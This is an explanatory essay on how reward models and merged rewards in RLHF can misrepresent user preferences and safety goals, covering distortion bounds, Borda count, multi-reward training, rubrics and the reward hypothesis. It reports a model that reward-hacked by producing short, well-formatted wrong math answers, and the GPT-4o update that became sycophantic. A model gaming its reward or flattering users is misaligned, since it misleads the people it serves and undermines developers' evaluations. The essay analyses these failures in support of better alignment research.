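Suppose each user's reward gap between responses A and B is k · (u(A) − u(B)), where u is the user's utility and k is a positive constant. The gap is 2 for 60% of users and −5 for the other 40%. A wins 53% of comparisons, so a reward model fitted to them gives A a reward 0.12 higher than B's. But the users' average gap is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.8, so the fitted reward favors the response with the lower average utility.

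The error occurs because the logistic function flattens out for large differences. B's supporters care 2.5 times as much about the choice as A's supporters do, but they pick their favorite only slightly more reliably (99.3% of the time against 88%). If the developer could ask each user the same question many times, these percentages would show how strongly each user felt, but the developer has only one comparison from each anonymous user.

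### Distortion and Borda voting

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this kind of loss as a ratio:

distortion = (highest average utility of any model within the KL limit) / (average utility of the trained model)

If training makes the model always give response A, the distortion in the example is 0.40 / 0.24, or 1.67. The distortion of a training method is the highest ratio it can produce for any population of users, given unlimited comparisons. When each user provides only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

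D = (k/2) · (1 + e⁻ᵏ) / (1 − e⁻ᵏ)

which is 2.53 for k = 5. To see why, suppose about 2.5% of users value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the rest value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.01. With the right share of users in each group, every pair of responses splits the vote evenly. The special response has 2.5 times the average utility of any other, but the data look like coin tosses whichever response is special. If there are many responses, a method will almost never find it.

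RLHF can do worse than this limit because it amounts to a voting rule called Borda count, which scores each response by the share of its comparisons that it wins. Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in 2023 that a fitted Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by these scores, and Gölz and colleagues build on that result. As the KL penalty weakens, RLHF puts all its probability on the response with the highest score.

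*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that this response may lose to another one head to head. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time and C 55% of the time, while B beats C 90% of the time. If developers compare all pairs equally often, A's Borda score is 55% and B's is 67.5%, so RLHF favors B. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since A's narrow wins don't show that people like it much. But without C in the data, RLHF would favor A, so a response that nobody would choose to deploy can decide between the other two. (Leaderboards that rank models with the same kind of fit share this property.)

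The table compares RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, in which the model trains against an opponent that is also trying to win.

| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | D (2.53 for k = 5) | D |
| RLHF | above D, at most D² (6.4 for k = 5) | can grow exponentially with k |

Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee because the trained model doesn't lose on average to any model within the KL limit. Write U for average utility and ℓ for (σ(k) − ½)/k. Gölz and colleagues prove that

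(win rate of x over y) − ½ ≤ k · ( U(x)/4 − ℓ · U(y) )

Let x be the trained model and y the allowed model with the highest average utility. The left side is then at least zero, so U(y)/U(x) is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals D. This bound limits the loss in average utility but doesn't prevent it. In the opening example, Nash learning without a KL limit also picks A, because A wins 53% of the time.

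### How a KL limit can make RLHF worse

A KL limit can leave RLHF choosing between two responses that were rarely compared directly in the reward model's training data. Suppose 97% of users value responses a, b and c at 0.2, 0 and 1, and the other 3% value them at 0, 1 and 0. If each user's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model that multiplies utility differences by k = 5, a beats b 71% of the time and has more than six times its average utility. But b beats c slightly more often than a does (3.6% of the time versus 3.2%), so a reward model trained almost entirely on comparisons with c can score b above a. If the KL limit keeps c out of reach, RLHF will then favor b.

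If almost all the recorded comparisons involve c, the reward model mainly learns how a and b do against c, so it gives b the higher reward. If the reference model almost never writes c, the KL limit keeps c rare, and RLHF picks b over a. Gölz and colleagues use a construction like this to prove that the distortion can grow exponentially with k. The distortion has no upper limit if developers choose the two responses in each pair in a correlated way.

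This weakness depends on a mismatch between the responses people compared and the ones the reference model writes. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues analyze RLHF with clipped rewards in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. They prove that without such a mismatch, its distortion grows only in proportion to k, the best possible rate. With a mismatch, it also grows with the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two distributions. Mismatches are common. For example, the developers of Olmo 3 took many of their DPO pairs from Qwen3 models. The theorems don't show how much such a mismatch reduces average utility.

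### What the worst case leaves out

These bounds are for the worst-case population, which may look nothing like a real one. If users choose their least favorite response over their favorite 1% of the time, k is about 4.6 and Nash learning guarantees a distortion of at most 2.34. Gölz and colleagues consider this quite reasonable for a worst case. The bound doesn't establish how large the distortion is in a typical case, or even that RLHF does worse than Nash learning there.

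Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured distortion using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They treated the ratings as utilities and simulated one comparison per person, in which the higher-rated coffee always won. This makes k infinite, so the worst-case bound is infinite too. They then calculated the distortion for everyone together and for each of five overlapping groups, such as coffee experts and people who work from home.

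The worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.28 under Nash learning. Serving all four coffees equally often, with no training, gave 1.12. Training on the pooled comparisons raised average utility for the whole population but lowered it for several groups. The researchers' method, which accounts for a user's groups, reduced the worst-off group's distortion to 1.08. They chose the groups partly by judgment after seeing some of the data. They also compared their method with Nash learning rather than RLHF, so the study can't establish how RLHF performs in practice.

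Group information can help because different people can then get different responses. In the opening example, giving each group its favorite would raise average utility to 0.64, from 0.40 for the best single response. But average utility doesn't count harm to anyone other than the users.

### Three goals with the same total

Several goals can also get lost in one reward even when people agree. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026), Yuan, Fan and colleagues trained models on math problems with separate rewards for a correct answer, the required format and an acceptable length. In that order, scores of (1,0,0) mean a correct answer that is badly formatted and too long, (0,1,0) means a well-formatted answer that is wrong and too long, and (0,0,1) means a wrong, badly formatted answer of acceptable length. With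 equal weights, all three total 1, so training treats them as equally good.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO. The table gives the model's average scores out of 100 on three math benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Merged average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
| Equal, fixed weights | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 |

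With fixed weights, the merged average rose by 29 points while accuracy fell by 18, because the model had learned to write short, neat, wrong answers. These answers score 0 for accuracy and 1 for each of the other two goals. Their total of 2 is higher than that of a correct answer that misses both other goals. Between training steps 35 and 40, the merged reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while training accuracy fell from 25.8% to 9.0%.

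A correct, neat and short answer would have totaled 3, so the shortcut did not earn the highest possible merged reward. The model got stuck on it because GRPO learns only from differences among responses to the same prompt, and here there were eight per prompt. As accuracy fell, training had few correct answers to reinforce. If all problems were equally hard, the chance that none of the eight responses was correct would have risen from 9% to 47%.

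The adaptive method raises the weight of any reward that is low, unstable or no longer improving. It produced the most accurate model, but that model had a lower merged average than the one trained with fixed weights. A developer choosing between the two by merged average would have picked the model that solved far fewer problems.

Doubling the weight on accuracy relative to the other rewards raised accuracy, but only to 45.92. With those weights (1.5, 0.75 and 0.75), a correct answer that misses both other goals gets the same total reward as a wrong answer that meets them. A larger weight on accuracy would give the correct answer the higher reward.

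Fixed weights did much less damage in other settings. With PPO, another reinforcement learning method, accuracy ended at 54.34, close to where it began. A weaker model, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, improved from 8.49 to 15.87. When the rewards were for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which tend to rise together, fixed weights raised Qwen3's average from 57.91 to 78.92, almost as high as the adaptive method's 79.50. Merging rewards seems most dangerous when one goal is much easier to satisfy than the one that matters most.

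### Trade-offs that a weighted sum misses

Some compromises can't win under any weights. Suppose a model can respond to a risky request in three ways:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | w |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 1 − w |
| Z | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so Z never has the highest total. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes such options as lying in a concave part of the Pareto front, the set of options that can't be improved on one goal without doing worse on another.

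If only averages matter, missing Z does no harm, because a model that alternates between X and Y averages 0.5 on both goals. But that model is completely unsafe half the time. A developer who wants every response to be moderately safe needs Z, and could get it by using the lower of the two scores as the reward. The lower score is still a single number, so the problem here comes from adding the scores rather than from using one reward.

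*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also objects that a weighted sum lets helpfulness offset a safety violation. Suppose helpfulness runs from 0 to 10 and a safe response earns a bonus of 5. A dangerous answer that scores 9 for helpfulness then beats a safe refusal that scores 2, by 9 points to 7. A bonus of 11 would prevent this if the developer knew for certain which responses were safe. If the developer has to multiply that bonus by a classifier's estimated probability that the response is safe, each extra point of helpfulness can offset an increase of about 9 percentage points in the estimated chance of harm.

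### Rubrics, reward vectors and hard constraints

Developers can wait longer before combining the goals into one reward. A rubric lists criteria for a judge to assess one by one, and a reward vector keeps a separate score for each goal. A hard constraint rejects any response that fails a requirement, however well it does otherwise.

In *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a language model identifies the differences between two responses and writes criteria for that pair. It then compares the responses on each criterion, using a scale from −2 to 2. The paper reports the best results on four reward-model benchmarks, including RM-Bench, and consistent gains when the system replaced a single-score reward model in training.

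People can inspect each verdict, but the system still combines the verdicts into a weighted average. If helpfulness has weight 2 and a verdict of +2, and safety has weight 3 and a verdict of −1, the average is (4 − 3)/5 = 0.2, and the less safe response wins. The system can rule out some failures altogether by using automatic checks as hard constraints. These checks work best for requirements that a program can verify, such as staying within a word limit or passing a unit test, whereas deciding whether an answer would help someone cause harm usually requires judgment.

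*STAGE* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a vector of 15 scores, including accuracy, creativity and ethical compliance. Training begins with a few goals and adds others one at a time, once the scores on the current goals are stable or a time limit runs out. The average over 16 held-out benchmark results rose from 32.78 to 44.81 for a small Qwen3 model and from 52.38 to 62.93 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Both final averages were more than 5 points above the best competing method's.

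STAGE also merges the active scores into one reward, giving more weight to the lower ones. High scores can still make up for low ones, but less than they would without the weighting. By its formula, a response that scores 0 on ethical compliance and 1 on the other 14 goals gets a reward of 0.84, while a response that scores 0.8 on everything gets 0.80. The benchmark average can't rule out such trade-offs either, because it also merges scores.

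Bao and colleagues argue for reward vectors, combined with hard constraints for priorities that must not be compromised. In a pilot, they gave four models 91 prompts that involved conflicting goals, legitimate disagreement or missing information. Only 13.7% of the responses handled the difficulty properly, and 27.2% did so at least partly. The pilot supports their claim that ordinary scores can hide such failures, but it compared finished models rather than training methods, so it doesn't show that hard constraints would have prevented them.

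### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, and began a full rollback three days later because a new reward signal had helped make the model sycophantic. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, which led to responses that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

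Adding a second signal to a reward can change which answer scores higher. Suppose a frank answer scores 1 on the primary signal and 0 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.4 and 1. If user ratings have 30% of the weight, the frank answer wins by 0.70 to 0.58. At 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.64 to 0.60, although neither answer's score on the primary signal has changed.

OpenAI's offline evaluations, run on fixed data sets before release, generally looked good, and the small number of users who received the update in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI's release checks did not include an evaluation for sycophancy, and the company decided to launch the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

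The A/B tests were a poor check on the new reward because both relied on users' immediate approval. If people tend to like flattery, that bias raises both the training reward and the test result. The testers' impressions were less precise but depended less on that approval. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches when proxy measurements or qualitative signals suggest behavior problems, even if A/B tests look good.

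Neither account includes measurements, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. Because the update combined several changes, the accounts don't show how much the ratings contributed. In the first account, OpenAI also says that one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users, and promises more personalization. That might help people who disagree about tone, but personalizing by approval alone would give the most flattery to the people who like it most.

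### Could one reward be enough in principle?

In 2021, David Silver and colleagues proposed that maximizing reward is enough to produce intelligence and its associated abilities. They argued that a single reward signal can represent weighted combinations of goals. Vamplew and colleagues accept that one reward may be enough for some abilities, such as learning and imitation, but not for the full range of social intelligence and language. They also point out that an agent needs to see each reward separately, not just the total, to adapt quickly when priorities change. Even if a single reward could produce general intelligence, they consider the risk of unsafe behavior too high.

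This dispute is about both what could make a system intelligent and what would make it safe, so evidence that weighted sums handle safety badly doesn't refute the claim about intelligence.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, study a related claim by Richard Sutton, that all goals can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a single reward. They neither confirm nor reject it, but prove exactly which preferences fit it. The first four conditions are the standard ones for expected utility:

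- Completeness: the person can rank any two outcomes or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: mixing both options with the same third outcome, in the same proportion, doesn't change which one the person prefers.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Common safety goals break some of these conditions. Someone who refuses any chance of catastrophe, however small, no matter how much help they would get in return, violates continuity. A cap on the failure rate violates independence. Suppose a developer wants the most helpful system that fails at most 1% of the time. Model A fails 1% of the time and is more helpful than model B, which never fails, so the developer prefers A. Now suppose half of all requests must go to a third model that fails 1.5% of the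 time. The system then fails 1.25% of the time with A and 0.75% with B, so the developer now prefers B. A fixed penalty per failure could reproduce either choice, but not both.

The average utility of all users, by contrast, meets all four conditions, so a single reward could express it exactly. In the opening example, the reward was wrong because the comparisons didn't reveal the average. A single reward can't always express majority choices, because the cycles described earlier violate transitivity.

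The fifth condition requires the reward for each step to depend only on that step, not on earlier ones. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that rewards of this kind can't express some tasks. Suppose an agent will face two related requests and should either grant both or refuse both. Whatever the rewards for each step, the two consistent patterns have the same combined total as the two inconsistent ones, so the consistent patterns can't both score higher than both inconsistent ones. A reward model that reads the whole record could express the task, so this limit matters mainly for agents that get a separate reward for each action.

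An agent given a reward vector still has to weigh its goals against each other. Vamplew and colleagues also want the agent to maximize some measure of utility, calculated from the whole vector. If that measure meets the conditions that Bowling and colleagues identify, a single reward could produce the same choices. The separate scores would still let a tester see whether a higher total came with a lower safety score.
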